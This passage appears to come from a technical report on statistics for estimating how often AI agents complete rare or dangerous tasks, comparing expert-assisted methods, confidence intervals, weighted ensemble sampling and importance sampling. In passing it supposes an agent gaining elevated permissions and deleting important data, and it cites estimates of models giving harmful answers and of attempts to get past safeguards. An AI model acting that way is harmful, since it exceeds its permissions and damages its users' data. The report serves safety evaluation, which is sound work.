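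More runs reduce this random error but don't correct the bias from the other settings. In the example with 5% acceptable actions, three assisted runs would all fail about 21% of the time at N = 10 and 9% of the time at N = 16. If failures are excluded, the evaluator would then have no estimate. Hundreds of runs would nearly always give an estimate, but it would settle above the true 5%, near 10.7% at N = 10 and 7.8% at N = 16.

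### What a fixed seed can do

A seed is the starting number for the software's random choices. If two experts use the same seed and the calculations are otherwise identical, they see the same first list. Once they choose different actions, the model's probabilities differ, so the same random numbers can produce different lists.

The experts would still disagree if they saw identical lists at every step, as the 54-fold difference between the lenient and strict experts showed. Setting a seed can make the agent's proposals easier to reproduce, but it doesn't affect what each expert accepts as progress.

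Evaluators can use the same seed to compare several experts' choices from the same first list. They should not use one seed for all of an expert's runs, because if the expert also chose the same proposal every time, the three runs would be identical and would not show how much the agent's results normally vary.

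## What an interval must cover

Højmark and colleagues reported each expert best-of-N estimate as a single number, averaged over at most three runs. An interval around that number should show how much the result might differ if the test were repeated. If a different expert might oversee the repeat, the interval must also cover variation between experts, which can't be estimated from three runs overseen by one person.

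### Three runs on a logarithmic scale

Suppose an expert oversees three successful runs and accepts the top proposal at every step. The runs take 4, 7 and 10 steps, so their estimates are 1/16, 1/128 and 1/1,024, and the average is 2.4%. The shortest run accounts for 88% of that average. If it had taken seven steps, the average would have been 0.55%.

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from −1.4% to 6.2%, even though a probability can't be negative. The calculation goes wrong because it treats differences between the estimates as additive, when each estimate is a product of factors. For example, one more easy step halves an estimate whether it was 6% or 0.1%.

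Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. In bits, the three results are evenly spaced at 4, 7 and 10. No interval in bits can convert to a negative probability. The examples below use base-10 logarithms, where one unit is a factor of 10 and one bit is 0.30 units.

The average is 7 bits with a standard error of 1.73 bits, so the 95% interval would run from 0.07% to 8.2% if the standard deviation were known. But the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from only three runs, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The standard correction uses Student's t distribution, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 4.30. The interval then extends by a factor of 175 in each direction, from about 1 in 22,000 up to the maximum of 100%.

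An average of 7 bits across runs converts to a probability of 0.78%, which describes a typical run. The average probability is 2.4%, so an evaluator should say which of the two the interval is for. If the base-10 logarithms of the probabilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average probability is about 1.5 times the typical one.

Failed runs have no logarithm, so they need a separate count. Even if all three assisted runs succeed, the long-run success rate could be as low as 29%, at 97.5% confidence.

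### What resampling can and cannot show

Bootstrapping is a common way to get an interval without assuming a particular distribution. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the observed results, allowing repeats, and calculates its average. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

Resampling three runs with replacement gives 27 equally likely draws. One draw repeats the lowest result three times and another repeats the highest, each with a probability of 3.7%. Because both probabilities exceed 2.5%, the 95% interval runs from the lowest result to the highest, or from 0.1% to 6.25% in the example. Three random results all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this nominal 95% interval contains the median only 75% of the time.

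Resampling can show how much an estimate depends on one unusual run. But it can't produce a result more extreme than those already observed, which is a serious limitation when rare high values account for most of the average. *Statistical uncertainty analysis for small-sample, high log-variance data* (2018) studied this problem in molecular simulation, where a few computationally intensive calculations can give answers that differ by orders of magnitude. Mostofian and Zuckerman drew samples of ten values from known distributions and checked how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true average.

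| Distribution of the values | Intervals containing the true average | Intervals entirely below it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | about 85% | about 12% |
| Power law | about 75% | about 23% |
| Even on a log scale, over 20 orders of magnitude | about 42% | about 55% |

Almost all the intervals that missed were too low, because many samples contained none of the large values that dominate the average. Mostofian and Zuckerman also tested the Bayesian bootstrap, which keeps every observed value and gives each a random weight. Its intervals were much narrower on a log scale and about as reliable, but too low about as often. In a safety test, an interval that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes an agent look less capable than it is.

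### Variation between experts and between runs

Resampling one expert's runs also can't show what another expert would have found. To include that uncertainty, the evaluator can treat the logarithm of each run's estimate as the sum of an overall average, a deviation that belongs to the expert and a deviation that belongs to the run. If E experts each oversee R runs, the variance of the mean is

expert variance/E + run variance/(E × R).

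An expert's deviation is the same in all their runs, so more runs by the same person don't average it out. The formula assumes the experts are a random, independent sample of the qualified people who might have overseen the test.

No one has measured either variance for expert best-of-N, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 log10 units between experts and 0.4 between runs by the same expert. With one expert and three runs, run variation alone gives a standard error of 0.4/√3, or 0.23, and a 95% range of 0.45 units either way. That is a factor of 2.8, so an estimate of 1% would have a range from 0.35% to 2.8%.

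Adding the expert variance raises the standard error to √(0.25 + 0.16/3), or 0.55. The range then extends by a factor of 12 in each direction, from 0.08% to 12%. If an evaluator reported the narrower range, without this variance, as a 95% interval, it would contain the average over all qualified experts only 59% of the time.

| Experts | Runs per expert | Standard error (log units) | 95% range, factor either way |
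|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 18 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.55 | 12 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.37 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

Three experts with one run each give a much more precise estimate than one expert with three runs, and a more precise estimate than even one expert with a hundred runs. However many runs a single expert oversees, the estimate is never more precise than the average of 1.64 runs by different experts.

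The spread among three runs by one expert reflects only the run variance. It would be the same whether experts differed by a factor of two or a factor of a thousand, so it can't show how much variation between experts is being left out. When three experts do one run each, their results vary both between runs and between experts, so the usual standard error includes both variances and the evaluator doesn't have to separate them. That standard error is still rough, because three results are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. With the t correction, a typical range would be a factor of about 39.

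To estimate the expert variance and the run variance separately, an evaluator needs at least two experts who each oversee at least two runs. The variance between the experts' averages is the expert variance plus the run variance divided by R, the number of runs per expert. The evaluator therefore estimates the run variance from repeated runs overseen by the same expert, divides it by R, and subtracts the result from the variance between the averages. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to agents' scores, using groups of at least three completed runs. It also repeats the analysis on only the runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, and warns that choosing runs by their outcome can bias the variance. Leaving out failed assisted runs carries the same risk.

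Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem, with tasks instead of experts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed repeated runs on 99 programming problems and found that repetition could narrow the intervals by at most 23%, because most of the uncertainty came from differences between problems. Treating every run as an independent result sometimes overstated and sometimes understated the uncertainty, by a factor of about two. The paper recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem, resampling whole problems instead of single runs, and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. The equivalent in an assisted test is to resample experts, keeping each expert's results together, which is impossible with only one expert.

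More elaborate models can handle several sources of variation at once. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models that divide the variance of benchmark results among its sources and estimate the difficulty of each item. An evaluator could add experts to such a model as another source of variance. But no model can estimate the effect of something the test never varied. If every run used the same temperature and list length, the interval applies only to those settings.

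### No success in ten runs

Unaided runs from a prepared state are simpler to analyse because each one either succeeds or fails. But the usual interval formula doesn't work when every run fails. The observed success rate is then zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval has no width. Bootstrapping has the same problem, because every resample also contains only failures.

A better approach is to find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the record. If the true rate is p, ten independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 2.5% gives a one-sided 97.5% upper limit of p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or about 31%. An agent that succeeds in almost a third of its runs would fail ten times in a row about 2.5% of the time.

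For larger numbers of failures, the limit is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of runs. It is 3.6% after 100 failures, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 37,000 failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give guidance for small evaluations like these. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula when samples are large. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3 to 100 results with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 results, the usual 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which works better near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely before the test. For ten failures, the common methods give these 95% intervals:

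| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% | 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson | 0% | 27.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% | 28.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% | 30.8% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact calculation above. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary, which is a fair objection for ranking models. For ruling out a danger, the extra two or three points seem worth having, because the exact limit's error rate stays within the stated level whatever the true success rate is. The Bayesian limit's error rate can exceed that level. If the true rate is 29%, ten failures occur 3.3% of the time, and each time the Bayesian upper limit of 28.5% is too low.

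Evaluators can't make up for a small number of runs by starting many and stopping them early. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers tests in which an unfinished run gives no information about its outcome. If an evaluator plans ten such runs but can finish only three, the paper's proven bound implies that any estimate of the full ten-run score has a typical error of at least 17 percentage points in the worst case.

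### Bayesian intervals for a chain of milestones

An upper limit on the success rate for a whole task has to combine the limits for its milestones. Multiplying the separate limits is valid, but the result is higher than it needs to be. If an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, the upper limit for each is 0.31, and the product is 0.31 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 110. For the task's success rate to be that high, the agent's success rate on all four milestones would have to be at the upper limit, and the chance of seeing forty failures would then be about 1 in 2.6 million.

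Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian method that combines all the milestones. It starts with a uniform prior for each milestone's success rate. After k successes in n runs, the updated distribution for that rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. A computer can draw one value from each milestone's distribution, multiply them to get a possible success rate for the whole task, and repeat this many thousands of times. The upper limit is the value that 97.5% of the products fall below. For the forty failures on "Implement paper", the upper limit was below 1 in 2,700.

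Some of that low figure comes from the prior. A uniform prior on each milestone favours low success rates for the whole task, because a product of several fractions is usually small. The prior median for the whole task is 2.5% with four milestones and 0.05% with eight. Dividing a task into more milestones therefore lowers the starting estimate, so an evaluator who does this should check how much the limit changes under other priors.

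Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that such a limit also differs in meaning from a confidence limit. It describes where the success rate probably lies, given the prior, whereas a confidence limit comes from a procedure that must have a low error rate at every possible success rate. Their rule, fixed in advance, gives a limit only if every run fails. For the same forty failures, it puts the chance of completing the task in one try at no more than 1 in 16,600. The two figures differ sixfold although they come from the same record and the same nominal level of 97.5%, so a report that gives only "97.5%" leaves out important information.

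### An interval around a biased estimate

All these intervals describe random error and are centred on the method's average estimate. If the method is biased, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value. The milestone method is biased against other routes to the goal, which is why seven of the ten final-answer success rates in the 2024 test lay outside their intervals. On "Scavenger hunt", the success rate was 79% and the interval's upper limit was 48%. Extra runs would have lowered that limit towards the estimate of about 39%.

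In the earlier example with experts, if the estimate is biased, greater precision quickly makes the interval less likely to include the right answer. Suppose that expert best-of-N gives a result ten times too low on average, a bias of one log unit, which is smaller than the error on several of the ten tasks. With one expert and three runs, the full 95% range contains the agent's true success rate 56% of the time. This falls to 23% with three experts and one run each, and to about 0.1% with ten experts.

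The wide interval from using fewer experts contains the true rate more often only because it excludes so little, so its higher coverage is not a reason to use fewer experts. But an evaluator who has not compared the method with end-to-end success rates on similar tasks should describe the interval as a range for the method's result, not for the agent's ability.

### What a failed attempt erases

An agent in the real world can try again after failing, so a limit for one try may not be the one that matters. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the "Implement paper" record to calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The number depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

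If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports up to 169 attempts. Such a run could end at 166 places in those attempts, each with a probability of at most 1 in 16,600, so the total stays just under 1%. A more exact, computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts. The limit is 166 when counted in complete tries from the start of the task.

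If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same record supports only 10 attempts. The four successes no longer have to be consecutive, and they can fall among the 10 attempts in 210 ways. An agent that has signed up for an online service, for example, will usually still have the account after its next step fails. One that triggers an alarm and gets locked out may have to start again. In many tasks, only some of the progress lasts.

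Collecting additional failures helps much more in one case than in the other. The table shows how many attempts keep the risk within 1% for a task with four milestones.

| Failures observed at each milestone | Attempts if a failure erases all progress | Attempts if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

When progress lasts, the number of attempts the evaluators can support stays close to the number of failures they observe at each milestone. To support a thousand attempts, they would need roughly a thousand failures at every milestone, which removes much of the benefit of dividing the task.

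All of these numbers depend on two assumptions. The first, the transport assumption, is that the agent does at least as well from the prepared states as after any history of its own, and it is untested. The second is that there is no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore present the calculation as conditional, not as a finding about the two Gemini models.

The evaluators can multiply the milestone probabilities only because of the transport assumption. They cite an older bound from software testing that allows the outcomes of different parts to depend on each other in any way. Applied to these forty short runs, it lowers the upper limit on the chance of completing the task in one try only to about 9%, about the same as forty failed runs of the whole task would.

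### A trial with many people

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistance in biology with enough people for the interval to include differences between them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Because the AI was helping the person, the trial measured how much the models improved people's work, not what an agent could do alone.

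The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect even a fairly large effect.

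A Bayesian model then combined the results from all five tasks, with an individual level of skill for each participant. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed with a language model as without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is meant to cover people and tasks that were not in the trial. The Bayesian model could estimate how much participants differ because there were 153 of them and each could attempt several tasks. An expert best-of-N test with one expert provides no data for estimating how much experts differ.

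Even with that many people, the upper end of the interval is 3.5 times the lower end, and the interval includes the possibility that the models made no difference or hindered participants. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the low completion rates had become clear, so it is weaker evidence than their planned outcome. The participants were mostly undergraduates in the Boston area using models from mid-2025, so the interval does not apply to trained biologists or newer models. The trial included many people but only five tasks, so its prediction for other tasks depends much more on the statistical model's assumptions.

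## Estimators that rely less on the expert

More runs and more experts narrow the interval around an expert best-of-N estimate, but they don't correct the method's scoring formula, which at least halves the estimate at every step. Højmark and colleagues proposed a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio, in which the expert judges the whole list of proposals instead of stopping at the first good one.

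### Counting the proposals that make progress

At each step, the model proposes N actions, and the software keeps any duplicates. The expert counts the k proposals that make progress and picks the best one, and the run continues from there. The share k/N estimates how often the agent would get through this step alone. The product of the shares is the estimate for the whole run.

This estimator multiplies the shares of proposals that make progress at each step, so an easy step hardly lowers the estimate. If nine, five and ten out of ten proposals make progress at three successive steps, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1, or 45%, whereas expert best-of-N can't give more than 1/8 for any three-step run. A proposal's position on the list no longer matters, and duplicates count towards the share.

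Højmark and colleagues give each step a beta distribution instead of multiplying the raw shares. They combine the steps as Phuong and colleagues did for milestones, which also yields an upper limit. They set both parameters of the prior to 1/50, so a step where k of ten proposals make progress gets an average rate of (k + 0.02)/10.04. For ten out of ten, this is 0.998, which leaves a small chance of failure. The uniform prior in the milestone method would give 11/12, or 0.917. Over 30 steps without a bad proposal, the estimate would be 94% with the weaker prior and 7% with the uniform one.

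### Results on the ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks as before, with three assisted runs per task and ten proposals per step.

| Task | Expert Completion Ratio | Unaided success rate, required order | Unaided success rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double then double | 98.4% | 96% | 96% |
| Food sales | 69.6% | 73% | 95% |
| Freon volume | 23.9% | 58% | 91% |
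| Scavenger hunt | 36.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Collatz sequence | 64.8% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret santa | 36.4% | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging program | 29.8% | 30% | 40% |
| Fibonacci square | 36.6% | 27% | 29% |
| Marathon pace | 8.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Agent script | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |

These estimates differ from the final-answer rate by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 55 for expert best-of-N, and their rank correlation with that rate is 0.77, compared with 0.06. They are even closer to the required-order rates, with an average difference of 8 points. This may be because an expert who judges progress by the planned milestones gives no credit for shortcuts.

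On "Debugging program", the estimate nearly equals the required-order rate, but the agent reached the right final answer in 40% of runs. On "Freon volume", the estimate is less than half of one of these rates and about a quarter of the other. With only three assisted runs per task, some of the good matches may also be luck.

The estimate for "Double then double" is 0.984, which the formula gives if all ten proposals make progress at each of eight steps (0.998^8 ≈ 0.984).

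Failed assisted runs counted as zero here but were excluded from the expert best-of-N average. Excluding them could only bring the expert best-of-N estimates closer to the unaided rates, so this difference can't explain why the new method did better.

Steps where acceptable actions are rare remain difficult. If one action in 100 is acceptable at some step, a list of ten usually contains none and the run fails. The average over many runs is right as long as failures count as zero, but with only three runs, all three would fail at that step 74% of the time. The other 26% of the time, the average of the raw shares would be at least 3.3%, more than three times the true rate.

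### What the count leaves out

The Expert Completion Ratio assumes that a proposal the expert doesn't count never leads to success. Suppose three of ten proposals make progress, and the agent recovers from the other seven half the time. The estimated success rate for the step is then 30%, but the true rate is 65%. Over four such steps, the estimate would be 0.8% and the true rate 18%. Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models get better at correcting their errors.

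The method also assumes that the agent is equally likely to finish the task after any proposal counted as progress. Suppose five of ten proposals make progress. After the best one, the agent finishes the task 80% of the time, and after each of the other four, 20% of the time. The true success rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 16%. But the expert continues from the best proposal, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If the expert instead continued from one of the five at random, the average estimate would be 16%.

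Højmark and colleagues chose the best proposal partly because they hoped it would later succeed more often than the alternatives. This makes sense for an upper bound, as does a clean prepared state, but it makes a point estimate too high. The two assumptions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the table can't show how much each contributed.

The count still depends on the expert's standards, and can be even more sensitive to them than expert best-of-N is. Suppose again that a lenient expert accepts 90% of proposals and a strict one accepts 50%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.8 per step, or about 360 after ten steps. With expert best-of-N, the difference was about 65-fold, because its factor never exceeds 1/2 and so understates how much more the lenient expert accepts. The expert also has more to read, because they must judge every proposal on every list.

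### Weighted ensemble sampling

The expert's judgement enters the estimate directly in expert best-of-N and the Expert Completion Ratio, but weighted ensemble sampling uses it only to decide where to allocate compute. Researchers introduced this method in physics in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind together, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026.

The software starts N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N, and the unaltered model writes the first part of each. At each checkpoint, the software groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in the rare event and decides how many of the N places each group will get in the next round. It fills each group's places by drawing from that group's partial outputs in proportion to their weights, so some get several copies and others disappear. It divides the group's total weight equally among the copies. The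 model continues every copy independently until the next checkpoint. After the last round, the estimate is the total weight of the outputs that contain the event.

For example, an agent might have eight partial runs, each with a weight of 1/8. One looks promising, so it forms its own group and gets four of the eight places. Its four copies have a weight of 1/32 each. The other seven runs, with a total weight of 7/8, share the remaining four places, so each survivor has a weight of 7/32. The weights still sum to 1. If two copies of the promising run succeed and everything else fails, the estimate is 2/32, or 1/16.

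Counting two successes in eight runs would give 25%, but the smaller weights correct for the extra attempts given to the promising run. If one survivor from the other group had also succeeded, it would have added 7/32 and raised the estimate to 28%.

### Why the grouping doesn't affect the average

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the software forms the groups. Let v be the chance that a partial output will end in the event if the model continues it alone. In the proof, they track the sum of each output's weight times its v. At the start, every output is empty, so the sum is the true probability. At the end, v is 1 for each output that contains the event and 0 for the rest, so the sum is the estimate.

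Extending the outputs doesn't change the expected sum. A partial run with a 10% chance of success may have a 20% chance or none at all after it is extended, but the average over all possible continuations is still 10%.

Copying doesn't change it either. Suppose a group has total weight W and gets n places. Each copy has weight W/n and comes from output i with probability wᵢ/W, where wᵢ is that output's old weight. The expected contribution of all n copies is

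n × (W/n) × (w₁v₁/W + w₂v₂/W + …) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …,

which is what the group contributed before. The number of copies cancels out, and adding up the groups gives the old sum whichever outputs were grouped together.

The proof requires two conditions. First, every group that contains an output must get at least one place. An evaluator who deleted the seven unpromising runs in the example would miss any successes among them, and the estimate would be too low on average. Second, the grouping and the number of places must depend only on what has happened so far. An evaluator who added copies of a run after seeing it succeed would make the estimate too high.

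### An expert who only sorts partial runs

This suggests that the expert could instead read the partial runs at each checkpoint and group them by how promising they look, while the agent chose all its own actions. A lenient expert and a strict one would form different groups, but their estimates would have the same expected value and differ only in how widely they vary. This is an inference from the proof and remains untested, because a program formed the groups in all the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

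The inference holds only if the expert does nothing except sort, because a hint or a repair would change what the agent does next. The expert's opinion also must not determine whether the final result counts as a success, because two experts who graded the same output differently would be estimating different quantities.

If the expert only sorted, more runs with the same expert would help, unlike in expert best-of-N. Repeating the whole procedure would reduce both the error from poor sorting and the ordinary random error. One expert would be enough for an unbiased estimate, though a poor sorter might need many more repetitions than a good one.

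### Unbiased but usually wrong

Poor sorting can make a single estimate very misleading. Suppose one of the eight partial runs would succeed half the time and the other seven never would. The right estimate from this point is 1/16, or 6.25%. The table compares an expert who picks that run, an expert who picks one of the others, and an evaluator who lets all eight runs continue without copying.

| Treatment of the eight runs | Average estimate | Standard deviation (points) | Chance that the estimate is zero | Smallest estimate above zero |
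|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right run gets four copies | 6.25% | 3.1 | 6% | 3.1% |
| No copying | 6.25% | 6.3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Wrong run gets four copies | 6.25% | 11.3 | 74% | 21.9% |

The expert who picks the wrong run gives estimates that are right on average, but most are zero and the rest are at least 3.5 times too high. Someone who saw only one or two of them couldn't tell they were wrong. In a safety test, the frequent zeros are more dangerous than the overestimates because they look like evidence that the agent can't do the task.

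Copying adds a variance of (W²/n) × V for each group, where V is the variance of the true chances of success within the group. V is zero if all the runs in a group have the same chance, so the expert only has to group runs with similar chances, without estimating the chances themselves. Groups that have a large W and mix high and low chances add the most variance, because the added variance grows with W².

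Copying also can't help much if all the difficulty is in a single step. If an agent must guess a password in one action and gets it right once in 10,000 tries, nothing earlier in the run shows which copies will guess correctly.

### Tests on stories and harmful requests

Liu and colleagues first had a 33-million-parameter story-writing model continue a fixed opening, and estimated how often an automatic classifier would rate the result as toxic. About a million plain samples gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Each weighted ensemble estimate used 14,336 samples. The table shows three ways of grouping the partial stories.

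| Grouping | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation (per 100,000) | Estimates of zero | Sample efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Model's internal state, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Plain sampling with the same budget would give zero about 84% of the time, so random grouping was worse than not grouping. The toxicity score gave few zeros but a wide spread, probably because the start of a story is a poor guide to how it will end. The best results came from comparing the model's activations early on and switching to the toxicity score later. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

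Even the best grouping in the table was only twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a typical estimate was still off by more than the probability being estimated. That grouping was also one of many combinations of layers and switching points, so its advantage may be partly due to selection. The reference value came from only about 13 toxic stories, which gives it an error of roughly 28%, too large to show whether a method's average was off by 1% or by 10%.

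The second test used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, with two openly released models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The event was a harmful answer to a fixed request, and each estimate used 1,024 samples. The Llama results are averages over five repetitions.

| Category | Reference from 10,000 plain samples | Grouping by internal state, then score | Grouping by score only |
|---|---|---|---|
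| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.77% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.06% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.40% |

For disinformation, the estimates with the better grouping had a reported spread of 0.52 percentage points, while 1,024 plain samples would have had a standard error of about 0.50, so the method was no more precise for an event this common. It did help for illegal goods, a rarer event, where the spread was 0.07 points compared with about 0.16 for plain sampling.

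An evaluator can also regrade existing outputs. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about six times as common, and reused their old samples from a different story opening. The best weighted ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the new reference. Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, which had learned to steer the model towards the original event, gave estimates about 60% too low. Regrading would be useful for testing agents, because evaluators could run a test once and then apply both a required-order rule and a final-answer rule.

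### What copying an agent would involve

A partial text is easy to copy, but copying a partial run of an agent means copying everything the agent has changed. The software would have to save and restore the machine's files, running programs and memory, along with the full record of messages. Virtual machines make this possible for tasks that stay on one computer. Copying a run is much harder if the agent has opened an account on a real website or sent an email, since four copies would share one account and could interfere with each other.

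The copies must also use different seeds, or their successes could be repeats of the same attempt. Each copy would need the same remaining time and message limit as the run it came from.

Evaluators who managed this would avoid two weaknesses of the milestone method. They would not need the transport assumption of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, because every copy continues a history the agent produced itself. Runs that miss an expected milestone would keep their share of the weight, so an unexpected route to the goal could still count. But if only a few runs get past a hard obstacle, hundreds of copies of those few would still share the same early mistakes, as the seven poorly written programs in "Agent script" did.

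Liu and colleagues tested only text generation, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has applied the method to tasks in which an agent uses tools over many steps. The theory may carry over, because a 2010 proof they cite covers processes in which the next step depends on the whole history.

### Iterative Unalignment

Evaluators can change the model so that the event happens more often, instead of copying promising outputs, and then correct the estimate for the change. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) does this by training small adjustments to the model's weights. The method is importance sampling with the exact importance weight, whereas expert best-of-N uses a convention in place of that weight.

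The software weights each output sampled from the altered model by the output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of the weights for outputs that contain the event, divided by the total number of samples.

During training, a score called a surrogate rewards the model for moving towards the event, while a penalty grows as its word choices depart from those of the original model. The software strengthens the penalty if the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it if they are more even than necessary. For an agent that might gain elevated permissions and delete important data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate that rewards any attempt at the delete command. This would also reward harmless failed attempts, but they would only waste samples, because only attempts that meet the exact definition of the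 event count.

A surrogate that overlooks some ways of reaching the event is more harmful. Suppose an event can happen in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The altered model takes the first way half the time and the second once in a million tries. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 samples, only the first way appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the rare test where the second way appears, the estimate is about 500 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every test gives a low one, and the even weights make it look reliable.

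### Results for very rare words

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token (a word fragment) somewhere in 10 to 50 generated tokens. The researchers could obtain reliable reference values for these events, even at probabilities near one in a billion, because the model assigns a probability to the target token at each position. Every ordinary sample therefore contributes information, even if the token never appears.

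They measured how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. The table shows typical sample counts for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

| Model | Length of output | Iterative Unalignment | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small | 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
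| Gemma-2 | 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

The figures for Iterative Unalignment exclude training, which took 38,400 samples for each event. With all computing included, the gain for this group of events on GPT-2 Small was about 1,750-fold at 10 tokens and 950-fold at 50. For common events, training used more computing than it saved. For one event, which required three given words in order and had a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as much computing as plain sampling.

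Events that combined several words in any order were harder, because the altered model had to cover every order. For these events, the largest saving in samples was 196-fold, or 11-fold with training included. The gains for single tokens were also smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small, though still very large.

Agents motivate this research, but the experiments involved no tools or actions. In principle, tool outputs would cancel out of the importance weight, since a command has the same effects whichever model wrote it, so evaluators would not have to copy the environment. Long agent runs are a more serious obstacle because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the altered model made each of 20,000 tokens in a run 0.1% less likely, that run's weight would be nearly 500 million.

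### Methods that climb towards the event

Subset simulation, the engineering method that resembles the milestone method, needs a graded score to rank samples by how extreme they are. The software keeps the most extreme tenth, generates new samples at least as extreme, and repeats. If two rounds each keep a tenth and 30% of the last samples show the event, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

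In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this to models they could only query from outside, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One behaviour they studied was excessively long answers, for which token count is a natural score. Their software built random prompts from vocabulary supplied by a second language model, and as few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate.

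Their result is the probability that a random prompt causes the behaviour. Each target model always gave its most probable answer, so all the randomness came from the prompts. An agent's success rate is a different quantity, because the task stays the same and the agent's actions vary. Their estimates changed considerably depending on which model supplied the vocabulary, and they describe these estimates as controlled comparisons, not forecasts of behaviour in ordinary use.

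Most agent tasks have no natural score like the length of an answer, so someone has to decide what counts as closer to success. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) tries to learn the score from data. It compares a neural network's internal representation of each sample with those of labelled normal cases and failures. On images of handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of ordinary subset simulation with a tuned score.

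Wang and colleagues report an average error of 2.6% on attempts to get past a language model's safeguards. The reference values had intervals of about ±28%, so the true error could be several times larger. The type of score that worked best on the images did worse on the language model, so someone still has to choose among the candidates.

They also prove a limit on how far the running estimate can exceed the true value, even if the evaluator stops early. Under the proof's assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high. This limit helps show that a danger is real, but ruling one out requires a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true value. The learned score also depends on labelled examples of the event, which an agent that has never completed a task cannot provide.

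## Several experts, written criteria and automated judges

Evaluators who rely on experts instead of weighted sampling can at least measure how much their results depend on the choice of expert. They can also try to reduce this dependence with written criteria, larger panels or automated judges.

### A study of expert dependence

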